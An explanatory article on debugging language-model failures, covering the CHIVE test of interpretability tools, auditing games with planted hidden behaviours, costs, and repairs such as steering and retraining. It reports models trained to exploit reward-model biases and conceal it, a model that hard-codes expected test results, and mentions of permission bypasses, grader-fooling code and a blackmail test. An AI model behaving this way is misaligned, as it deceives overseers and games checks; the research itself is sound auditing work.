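In one investigation, Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program that contained the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers (87%), typically giving it as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. With the names "upper" and "lower", it appeared in 57%. Keeping the original names and adding a comment that explained what the parameters do reduced the error only to 73%. Gemma was evidently relying on the names instead of the arithmetic.

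Karvonen and colleagues took the right answers from the measured effects of the edits, because the agent's explanations can be incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item claims that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it changed it by at most 15. The false claims are plausible, because the agent had thought those edits worth trying. The researchers removed claims that had vague mechanisms, effects that did not recur, or edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

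Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original transcript with one claim at a time and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In other runs, it could also query one of three tools up to five times. The first was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The second was the NLA, which described the activations at up to 32 tokens per query. The third was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which listed the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens.

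The table gives the scores for Opus 4.8 and two other predictors. Each score is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Evidence available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
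| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA. The result was the same when the researchers changed the number of queries or tokens, studied the smaller model Qwen3-8B instead of Gemma, or put back the claims they had filtered out. Scores also didn't improve when they had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the instructions for each tool.

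### Why the tools did not help

The predictors used the tools' output. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. More than four-fifths of these changes were towards "this edit will have no effect". Accuracy therefore rose from 74% to 81% on the false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on the true ones.

In one case where the NLA's descriptions helped, Gemma had misread code from a decompiler, a program that turns machine code back into source code. The descriptions repeatedly gave the same wrong interpretation and never mentioned decompilers. This suggested, correctly, that Gemma had memorised the interpretation and would repeat it even without the surrounding code.

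In another case, the NLA made the prediction worse. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and Gemma had copied it from there. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA described the model as thinking of famous streamers. With that description, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without it, the predictor had traced the name to the default setting.

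The tools' outputs nearly always described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. The NLA descriptions that Opus requested stated the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Checking every token in the transcript raised this only to 1.2%, so Opus would have found few more links by looking elsewhere in the transcript.

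Weaker hints were more common. A judge found at least one description supporting the suspected link for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones. The hints alone scored 0.60 on these claims, while the transcript alone scored 0.77. The hints mostly repeated what a careful reader could already see in the transcript, and adding them to it raised the score by 0.001.

### What the transcript can and can't show

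Reading a transcript is not a reliable way to find a cause either, since a score of 0.81 leaves many errors. CHIVE's correct answers come from prompt tests, and an engineer who can edit the prompt and rerun the model doesn't need to predict the result. The study therefore compares internal tools with transcript reading and judges both against prompt tests.

Written reasoning may make a transcript more informative. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, the transcript-only score was 0.87, and the tools still added nothing. But the reasoning could also mislead. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, the model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers and gave its popularity as the reason. When the show was moved from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30.

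The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted these changes about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same transcripts. But a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen did equally well, and Qwen likewise matched Llama at predicting Llama's behaviour. The training evidently taught general patterns in the target model's behaviour, and there was no sign that a model could use information about its own workings that other models lacked.

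### How far the negative result reaches

CHIVE tested tools that read activations, but not attribution graphs, latent attribution, activation patching or steering. It excluded interventions because changing an activation comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess. CHIVE suggests that the missing causal link may not be visible in activations, and that finding it may require tracing the circuits. Alternatively, the link may be visible there but current tools fail to reveal it. Attribution graphs and latent attribution are designed to estimate this kind of link, so the result is not evidence against them, but neither has passed a comparable test.

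Karvonen and colleagues also left out any behaviour that appeared in fewer than 30% of the answers to a prompt, because 30 samples are too few to measure rare events well. The study therefore doesn't cover intermittent faults, which are often the hardest to debug in deployed models.

In a blog post, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what the study means for Anthropic's system cards, which rely on similar tools. Most of CHIVE's behaviours were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. System cards cover more elaborate behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more distinctly. They can also focus on the most specific and surprising outputs, while CHIVE measured the average case. And they often make claims about what a model believed, which may be useful to know even if the belief did not cause the action.

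These distinctions are reasonable, but the last one is a weaker defense than it seems. A system card's report that a model saw its bypass of a permission as legitimate reassures readers only if they assume the model would otherwise have held back. That assumption is a causal claim, the kind CHIVE tested. The blog post adds that most system-card cases do not report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the tool contributed.

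#### Could someone have guessed the causes?

Defenders of NLAs often say that NLAs are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which other methods can then check. Karvonen and colleagues also examined this claim by describing four behaviours from the original NLA study, without the causes, and asking Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 for their five best explanations, ten times each. Both models' training data predated the original study.

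For the replies in the wrong language, Opus 4.1 ranked the mistranslated training examples first among possible causes in 9 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.5 ranked them first in 3 attempts and in its top three in 6. For answer thrashing and the ignored tool result, both models ranked the published cause in their top three in every attempt.

This weakens the case for internal evidence in the language-switching investigation, which is otherwise the best example from a Claude model. An engineer with three guesses could have searched the training data for each, so the NLA was probably not necessary. However, the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions and may have chosen details that pointed towards them. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one is right, and an NLA might still help an engineer decide what to check first.

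### Where internal tools did help

Internal tools have done better in auditing games. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and an investigator tries to find it without being told what it is. The researchers measure how much more often investigators succeed with a particular tool than without it. In an early game from 2025, three of four human teams uncovered the hidden objective.

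Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the model from that game, the variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that puts chocolate into every recipe. It had been trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the graders used in reinforcement learning. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the investigator, and won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting the biases.

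According to Anthropic, the investigator won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, with no access to the training data in either case. SAEs did not reliably help. The NLA was a real advantage, but the investigator still failed at least 85% of the time and didn't find significantly more of the odd habits. The NLA's descriptions mainly helped it connect a habit it had already noticed to the motive behind it.

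Two details of the design favoured the NLA. It started as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned about the invented study, although an NLA for a production model would have the same advantage. The researchers also changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rule undervalued it. When the investigator could search the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and adding the NLA did not improve the results.

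#### AuditBench

A single altered model may happen to suit a particular tool, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, covering 14 behaviours such as constant flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

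With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all worked from outside. Each used a helper model to create many varied inputs for the target:

- asking the target to continue raw text, without the usual chat format (58.0%)
- having it write the user's next message (53.2%)
- writing the beginning of its reply and letting it continue (51.6%)

How much the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, the tools made almost no difference. Where the training against confession was stronger, the investigator did nearly 4 points worse with the tools than with chat alone.

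One target was sceptical of laws to regulate AI, and the investigator identified this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat. SAE features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about particular policies, and it then succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two outside tools. Another target gave Anthropic researchers only praise. No internal tool helped the investigator find this behaviour. When it had the model write user messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in up to 15 of 16 runs.

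The investigator sometimes had good evidence and failed to use it. In a model that cheated by writing the expected test results into its code, the SAE showed features for the format of programming contests, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator was Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between having evidence and using it may narrow as investigators become more capable.

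#### What a planted fault makes easier

Training a model narrowly to have one odd behaviour tends to leave content in its activations that is unrelated to the current prompt. Suppose someone had trained the support assistant to secretly promote Russian. A feature for Russian might be active even when a customer asked about opening hours, and an investigator could pick it out because nothing in the question explained it. Karvonen and colleagues describe the same strategy for models that keep a secret word. The investigator looks at the concepts active just before the reply begins and flags any that appear nowhere in the conversation.

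There is less to find this way when a fault arises naturally. In the randomNum case, the cause was the pair of names in the user's code. An engineer could see them without any tool, but the hard part was working out that they mattered more than everything else on the page.

Another difference is that investigators in an auditing game know that something is wrong and have to find out what, while someone debugging a product usually starts with the bad output and has to find out why it happened. Success in the games is therefore better evidence that a tool can reveal an unknown tendency than that it can explain a known failure.

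### How often the tools are wrong

A tool that helps on average can still mislead in a particular case, so an engineer needs to know how often its output is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim in its descriptions against the text. They report that NLAs produce false claims at a substantial rate, and that further training barely changes that rate.

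Most of the errors were close to correct. For example, when a passage discussed Korean historical records, the NLA named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. Based on this test, the researchers advise trusting themes and repeated claims more than single details.

The researchers also tried using the NLA's reconstructor to detect errors. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the test was too noisy to be of much use for judging any single claim.

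Activation oracles have a related problem. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own, simple changes to a question's wording shifted scores by about 10%. The oracles also confidently made things up, sometimes based on what the question suggested. These were fairly basic oracles trained on a single dataset, so better ones may be more stable.

#### How closely attribution graphs match the model

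An attribution graph can't contain an invented quotation, but it describes a substitute for the model. Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of a graph rests on features and how much on unexplained error. In the graph for one prompt, features and prompt tokens supplied 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered. But only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, because small gaps at each step add up.

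Pruning adds another gap. For a prompt about an acronym, the default settings kept 55 nodes and gave a score of 0.70 on the first of these measures. Pruning less raised the score to 0.87 but left 236 nodes to interpret.

Changing features in both the substitute and the original model produced effects one layer later that had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over later layers, as the two models diverged, the size of an effect could become badly wrong even when its direction was still roughly right, and larger dictionaries made this worse. An engineer can therefore trust a graph more for which features promote which than for how strongly they do so.

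Even so, graphs contain useful causal information. A feature's influence in the graph was a much better predictor than its activity level of how ablating it would affect the output. CHIVE's predictors had no estimate of influence, because the SAE showed them only which features were active.

#### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

Earlier doubts about SAEs came from a 2025 study in which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They trained probes on some datasets and jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE latents to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on unfamiliar requests.

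Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the full activation was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single SAE latent could not fit even the training examples, and one using about 20 latents fitted them but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activation, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some relevant information.

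The SAE helped find mistakes in the data. It showed that harmful and harmless examples differed in their formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a probe could have learned those differences instead of harmful intent. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such problems about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the team had looked hard for a strong alternative.

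Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority after this, although Smith and colleagues still considered SAEs promising for exploring mysterious failures. The later OpenAI and Alibaba studies partly support that view, but those researchers used latents to choose interventions and then measured the results. SAEs rarely helped when investigators only read which latents were active, as in CHIVE and most of AuditBench.

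### Confirming a suspected cause

Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from activation readers as suggestive, and ideally checking them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also see value in separating what the transcript shows from what only the tool revealed. For the shop's engineer, this means writing down the likely causes before opening the NLA. Otherwise, a description that mentions a non-native speaker may seem like a discovery even though the customer's phrasing had already suggested it.

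The engineer should then work out what each explanation predicts. If "I travel on Friday" causes the Russian replies, replacing it with "I leave on Friday" should sharply reduce them, and changing the parcel to a letter should not. Each edit should change only one thing. The second edit is as important as the first because a fragile behaviour may disappear after almost any change to the prompt.

The number of replies matters too. With 30 for each version, a fall from 26 Russian replies to 1 is unmistakable, but a fall from 12 to 6 could easily be chance. To be confident about the smaller fall, the engineer would need several times as many replies.

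Some suspected causes can't be isolated by editing the prompt. If a model behaves well because it internally represents the scenario as a test, without saying so in its output, rewriting the scenario to seem more realistic will also change other details that could affect its behaviour. The engineer then has to intervene on the representation itself. In the shop's case, the engineer could return the "non-native speaker" feature at "Friday" to its level in the "leave" message, which avoids steering too strongly. A change of the same size in a random direction serves as a control. If the first change brings back English and the random one leaves the reply in Russian, that is evidence that the model was using the feature to choose the language.

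## What does each approach cost, and how fast is it?

The shop's engineer can test the phrase "I travel on Friday" with a short script and ordinary access to the support assistant. Returning a "non-native speaker" feature to its normal level takes more preparation, because someone must first train a dictionary for that model and find the feature in it. Each approach takes some work to set up, once per model, and more work for every failure a team investigates. Some of the lowest published figures for this work leave out the set-up.

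### Editing the prompt

Prompt-level debugging needs almost no set-up. An investigation on the scale of CHIVE takes 30 replies to the original prompt and 30 to each of 5 to 15 edits, or 180 to 480 replies in total. If a reply has 200 tokens, the largest investigation produces 96,000 tokens, which costs about $1 before grading at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. The model can write the replies to one edit in parallel, so most of the time goes into thinking of the right edits.

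Rare faults are more expensive to study this way. If the assistant answers in Russian once in 100 replies, the engineer needs about 3,000 replies to collect 30 Russian ones. Testing ten edits with 3,000 replies each takes 30,000 replies, which cost $60 at the same length and price. For a fault that appears once in 10,000 replies, the same test would cost $6,000.

### Preparing the internal tools

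To use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a team has to train the dictionary and label its latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labelling as the slowest and least reliable stage. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't report what their dictionary of two million latents cost to train. Their method saves labelling work, since an engineer has to interpret only the top-ranked latents.

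Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each, or 576 GPU-hours. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the rate Goodfire uses in its own estimates, this costs $1,440. That excludes the earlier training on Claude's summaries and any failed runs, and it covers an NLA that reads only one layer.

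Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the process may take too much compute and time for the largest models. But if the cost grew in proportion to size, an NLA for a model ten times as large would cost about $14,400 in GPU time, a small sum for a company that can train such a model. Staff time and release delays may be bigger obstacles.

A developer may be able to train one NLA and use it on many versions of a model, instead of training a new one for each. Anthropic usually trains its NLAs on an early version, and they seem to work on other versions of the same model, although the researchers didn't study this carefully.

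Training an NLA also takes skill. *Exploring generalization in NLAs*, an independent replication, found that the verbalizer learned to exploit a fixed reconstructor, while changing the reconstructor at every step turned the reward into noise. Retraining it every ten steps worked. Training a verbalizer for each of the 28 layers would have been too expensive, so the replication tested one trained on layer 20 on activations from all of them.

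#### Cheaper tools and ready-made ones

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reduces the compute needed by having a small model describe a larger model's activations. One pass through the data in each of two training stages took a total of 14.3 GPU-hours when a 4-billion-parameter model described the activations of a 12-billion-parameter one, compared with 33.6 GPU-hours when the larger model described its own. Storing the larger model's activations in advance saves compute because that model doesn't have to run during training. The small model was slightly less accurate, with a validation loss of 1.66 instead of 1.60.

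Another option is to train only a small adapter, an add-on that lets a model describe vectors from its own activation space. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), this took 4 to 6 hours on one A100, an older GPU, for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For models with about 70 billion parameters, it took 9 to 15 hours on three A100s. Training the adapter requires labeled vectors, which someone has to produce first.

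Testing the adapters used more compute than training them. The researchers estimate 50 to 80 GPU-hours for all their training runs and about 136 for evaluation. Scoring descriptions of SAE latents took more than half of the evaluation time.

Users of some open-weight models can skip the set-up. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, offers NLAs that Anthropic trained for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. By default, a researcher can send 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, or 1,920 tokens an hour in total. The customer's 20-token message would need two requests. A 10,000-token conversation would need 625 requests and take more than five hours.

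Each of these NLAs reads one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, which was too late to reveal the hidden motivation in Anthropic's altered Claude Haiku 3.5. An engineer who needs an earlier layer has to train another NLA.

### Examining one failure from the inside

Once a team has a dictionary, the compute and time required depend on how the team searches it. Ablating two million latents one at a time takes two million forward passes for a single reply, or about 5.6 hours at an assumed 100 passes per second. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of replies in their first experiment, and ablating every latent for all 70 replies would take about 16 days at that rate.

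Latent attribution needs one forward and one backward pass per reply. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so 70 replies require about as much computation as 210 forward passes. At the same speed, this would take about two seconds, plus the time to calculate the scores.

The steering tests that follow take far more compute than the search. Sampling 30 replies for each of the top 100 latents requires generating 3,000 replies, more than six times as many as in the largest prompt investigation. Testing 1,000 latents, as Wang and colleagues did, would require 30,000.

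Attribution is more competitive when a fault is rare. Once one customer reports a Russian reply, the engineer can score that saved reply with the same two passes, whether the fault appears once in ten replies or once in 10,000. Testing steering by counting new Russian replies would lose this advantage, so the engineer can instead measure how much each intervention lowers the probability of the saved reply, though this shows less about what the model would write in its place.

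#### Reading activations with an NLA

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of the customer's message would produce 10,000 tokens. Anthropic repeated this step five times when it investigated the break-ins, to filter out details the NLA had invented at random. Doing the same here would produce 50,000 tokens. For a short prompt, reading activations therefore takes about as much compute as editing the prompt, if an NLA already exists.

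For a 10,000-token transcript, one round of descriptions comes to 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. They have to choose which sections to read, so they can miss the important one, as happened with their 50-token samples in the blackmail test. NLAs also take too much compute to run on every token of a large reinforcement learning run, though SAEs or probes might not. Anthropic says it is working on making NLAs more efficient.

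The descriptions do save human effort, since another model can search, group or summarise them.

#### The hours behind an attribution graph

Attribution graphs take much more human work. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that understanding the circuits in a graph took a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published at the same time, reports that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

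If each attempt takes three hours and one in four succeeds, a useful explanation takes 12 hours of expert time on average. At an assumed $100 per hour, that is $1,200, nearly the cost of the GPU time for the Gemma NLA. A team that investigates failures regularly would soon spend more on people than on training its tools.

Anthropic suggested that AI assistance might help researchers understand graphs for longer prompts. Language models now do much of the work with other internal tools, including in CHIVE, but CHIVE did not test graphs. The 2025 figures are therefore a poor guide to the cost of a graph when a current model does the analysis.

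### Searching the data and training again

Goodfire researchers studying harmful requests in OLMo 2 ranked the same 378,000 preference pairs in three ways, so the search costs can be compared directly. Ranking by activations took about 12 H100-hours, or $30. The gradient-based method took 128 H100-hours, or $320, and having GPT-5-mini judge the responses cost $500 in fees.

The $30 does not include building the behaviour vector. For that, two checkpoints each answered 8,000 requests 100 times with a formatting constraint and 100 times without, producing 3.2 million responses, all graded by GPT-5-mini. Using the same model to judge the 756,000 responses in the preference data cost $500. At that rate, grading the 3.2 million would cost about $2,100, several times as much as any of the rankings.

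The researchers kept only 150 of the 8,000 requests, so a smaller search would probably have been enough. Even so, the set-up could reverse the ranking of the three methods. The gradient-based method also needs examples of the fault, while an LLM judge needs only a description of what to look for.

Goodfire claims in its marketing (*Understand and debug your AI model*) that it reduced a language model's hallucinations by 58% by using interpretability to guide training, at about one-ninetieth of the cost per intervention of an LLM judge. The cost per intervention is a poor guide to the total cost if the tools were expensive to prepare.

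Once the examples are found, fixing the model by changing its data takes at least one more training run, and usually several, because nobody knows in advance how many examples to change. Testing both removal and relabelling on three different numbers of examples takes six runs. With OLMo 2, the researchers could restart from the checkpoint just before preference training, but fixing a fault from pretraining would require repeating much more of the training.

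Each new model then needs testing. To measure the original fault, the researchers generated 100 responses to each of 120 prompts, or 12,000 responses for every checkpoint and version of the prompts. Testing six retrained models as thoroughly would take 72,000 responses, plus more to check that the repair had not damaged other abilities.

### Silico, an agent that runs the experiments

In 2026, Goodfire launched Silico, a platform that automates much of this work. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes an agent that plans experiments, runs them and returns the results. Silico also offers debugging and "health checks" for problems such as undertraining. These descriptions are Goodfire's own, not independent findings.

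Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, described the process in *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The agents propose explanations of what parts of a model do, test them with several tools and try to refute them. They also set up the code and GPUs, a task Balsam considers a major obstacle with trillion-parameter models. A human chooses the questions and can inspect the code and evidence behind each result. Balsam spoke of letting the agent work on a big question for a day or two.

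The Cognitive Revolution gives the enterprise price as $1,000 per seat per month. Balsam said the subscription includes enough credit for roughly 5 to 10 autonomous experiments a week. That is about 22 to 43 a month, or $23 to $46 each. The same credit pays for GPU time, so large experiments use it up faster. Customers who bring their own GPUs pay Goodfire nothing for compute.

An experiment may not find the cause of a problem. If one in ten experiments led to a confirmed cause, each confirmed cause would cost $230 to $460, plus the time of the person checking the results. The price may change. Balsam said Goodfire was not making significant money from the subscription, but the company hopes to lower the price as its agents use fewer tokens.

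The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, compares Silico with Goodfire's research engagements, in which Goodfire's engineers work with a customer. An engagement can easily cost seven figures, and Labenz calls the Silico subscription two orders of magnitude more affordable. One seat costs $12,000 a year, so a $1 million engagement costs about 83 times as much as one seat, but only about 8 times as much as ten. Unlike the subscription, an engagement includes specialists who know which experiments are worth running. Balsam expects skilled people to keep getting more out of the agents than less skilled people do.

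The most relevant cost example is a reinforcement learning run that collapsed, leaving the model starting every response with the same token. According to the podcast's notes, a user restored variety by editing the model's weights instead of repeating the run. If the account is accurate, one such repair could save many times the price of the subscription, but the account comes from the vendor's side and gives no figure for the saving.

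### The three approaches side by side

The set-up cost per failure falls as a team investigates more failures. The $1,440 for the Gemma NLA adds about $14 to each case when spread over 100 cases. A team with a single puzzling reply would have to justify the whole amount, and would usually do better to start with prompt edits.

Faster tools shorten only part of the time to a fix. In the public post-mortems from OpenAI and Anthropic, engineers also lost time before they noticed a problem or could reproduce it.

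In the table, an empty cell means that there is no published figure to give.

| | Prompt-level debugging | Internal investigation | Data-level debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Prompts and replies | Weights, activations and the ability to intervene | Training data and the ability to retrain, plus weights for some rankings |
| Set-up | A script for sending and grading prompts | 576 H100-hours for one NLA on Gemma 3 27B, without its preparatory training | 3.2 million graded responses for the OLMo 2 behaviour vector, but no vector for an LLM judge |
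| Cost per case | 150 to 450 replies, plus 30 to the original prompt | Two passes per reply and steering tests on 100 latents, or about 500 tokens per activation with an NLA | $30 to $500 to rank 378,000 pairs, plus at least one training run |
| Turnaround | | A few hours of human work per attribution graph in 2025 | |
| Typical failure | Finds a trigger but not the mechanism, or misses a rare fault | Gives a plausible but false description, or highlights a latent with little influence | Removes the highest-ranked examples without changing the behaviour |

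## Once a cause is found, what is changed, and does the fix hold?

Suppose the shop's engineer has confirmed that the "non-native speaker" feature makes the assistant reply in Russian. The developer could remove the mistranslated conversations and retrain the model, fine-tune it briefly on correct examples, suppress the feature while the model runs, or edit the weights. The shop could also leave the model unchanged and block the bad replies. Any of these might fix the reply to the test message and still leave or cause problems elsewhere, so the engineer also has to check other messages, including those from customers who do write in Russian, and the model's other abilities.

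### Training on better data

One fix is to remove or relabel the training examples that caused the fault. This prevented most of the harmful replies in OLMo 2. The fix lasts only if the developer also keeps such examples out of later datasets. OpenAI found the source of the goblins too late to do this for GPT-5.5.

A small corrective fine-tune trains the existing model further on good examples. It can work even if nobody knows which earlier examples caused the problem. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples to repair most of the misalignment they had caused in GPT-4o. But good test results don't show whether the new training removed the old tendency or only suppressed it. A suppressed tendency could return with later fine-tuning, so the engineer should keep the failing prompts and rerun them after every training run.

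### Suppressing a feature while the model runs

A developer who can't wait for retraining can steer the model instead. One method, used in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), is to clamp an SAE latent to a fixed value. The software encodes the activation, changes that one latent, decodes the result, and adds back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct from the original activation. If the "non-native speaker" latent is at 4 and the software clamps it to 1, the activation moves by −3 times the latent's direction and is otherwise unchanged.

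Holding the latent down is quick and easy to reverse, but it affects every message, including those from customers who write in Russian, unless the shop adds a rule for when to apply it.

#### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with simpler ways of changing a model's replies. They used two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and tested two layers in each, with 500 concepts per layer. Each method had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 2 on how well they included the concept (*c*), followed the instruction (*i*) and read as fluent text (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

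**score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)**

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a method gains nothing by forcing the concept into gibberish.

The researchers also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept in existing text, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
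|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which trains a small change to the activations | Not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
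| SAE latent chosen for its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored highest, followed by the two fine-tuning methods, which needed only 72 examples per concept. Prompting improved with model size, from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1 fell from 0.57 to 0.52. The gap could be wider in the much larger models that companies deploy, but AxBench didn't test any.

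AxBench measures how well a method adds a concept, but a repair usually has to remove something. If the shop's instruction to "answer in English" has already failed, AxBench results are little reason to keep rewording it.

Later work has narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that poor labels explained the SAEs' weak results, so they relabelled latents by matching their activity to the topic tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. With the new labels, steering worked almost as well as LoRA on topics from several forums, but still not as well as prompting. But they kept only the 50 best matches from each set, and an engineer repairing a fault needs a particular feature, which may not have a good match. They also describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production.

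*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses steering that imitates the changes a prompt makes to activations. This method beat prompting on the two AxBench settings reported, one for each model. The improvement came from answers that included more of the concept, but the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant. Adding steering to a prompt improved instruction following over the prompt alone, but made some models less coherent. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured eleven kinds of side effect and found no steering method that beat prompting on both effectiveness and side effects.

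#### What steering does to other abilities

In AxBench, stronger steering always lowered the score for following instructions, whatever the method. Steering often has only a small effect on general knowledge. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which moderate steering lowered scores by only a couple of percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations instead of adding to them, and mostly preserved benchmark accuracy at every angle, except in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that did worse at about a third of the angles.

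How much a steering method damages a model's other abilities can depend on the behaviour it targets. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that one method largely preserved Llama 3.3 70B's abilities when steering towards compassion, but lowered its MMLU score by 16 points when steering towards honesty. Ordinary text fell on the wrong side of the method's boundary for honesty, so the method steered harmless inputs too.

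Knowledge tests can also miss the damage. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering usually changed accuracy on two such tests by less than 5%, yet made jailbreaks more successful. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one often changed many others. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects, so the engineer can't rule out side effects by checking that the direction for Russian is unlike the direction for, say, refusing requests. The paper's forecasting method ranks the likely side effects better than similarity does, which could help the engineer decide what to test.

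The repair may not hold for new messages either. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites evidence that steering often transfers poorly to unfamiliar or slightly reworded prompts, and that it has the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. A vector that works on "I travel on Friday" might do nothing for "my flight is on Friday", and could make Russian more likely for a few customers even as it becomes less common overall. The engineer should therefore check results for individual messages as well as the overall rate.

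### The place to edit may not be where the cause is

Editing the weights makes a change permanent, with no extra software at run time. For example, a developer can stop a layer from writing along a direction *d* of length 1 by replacing its output weights *W* with

**W′ = W − d dᵀ W**

If the removed direction *d* is (1, 0), an output of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The edit applies to every message, so it also removes any legitimate use of that direction. Other methods change a single fact. ROME alters the weights of one multilayer perceptron, and MEMIT spreads the change over several.

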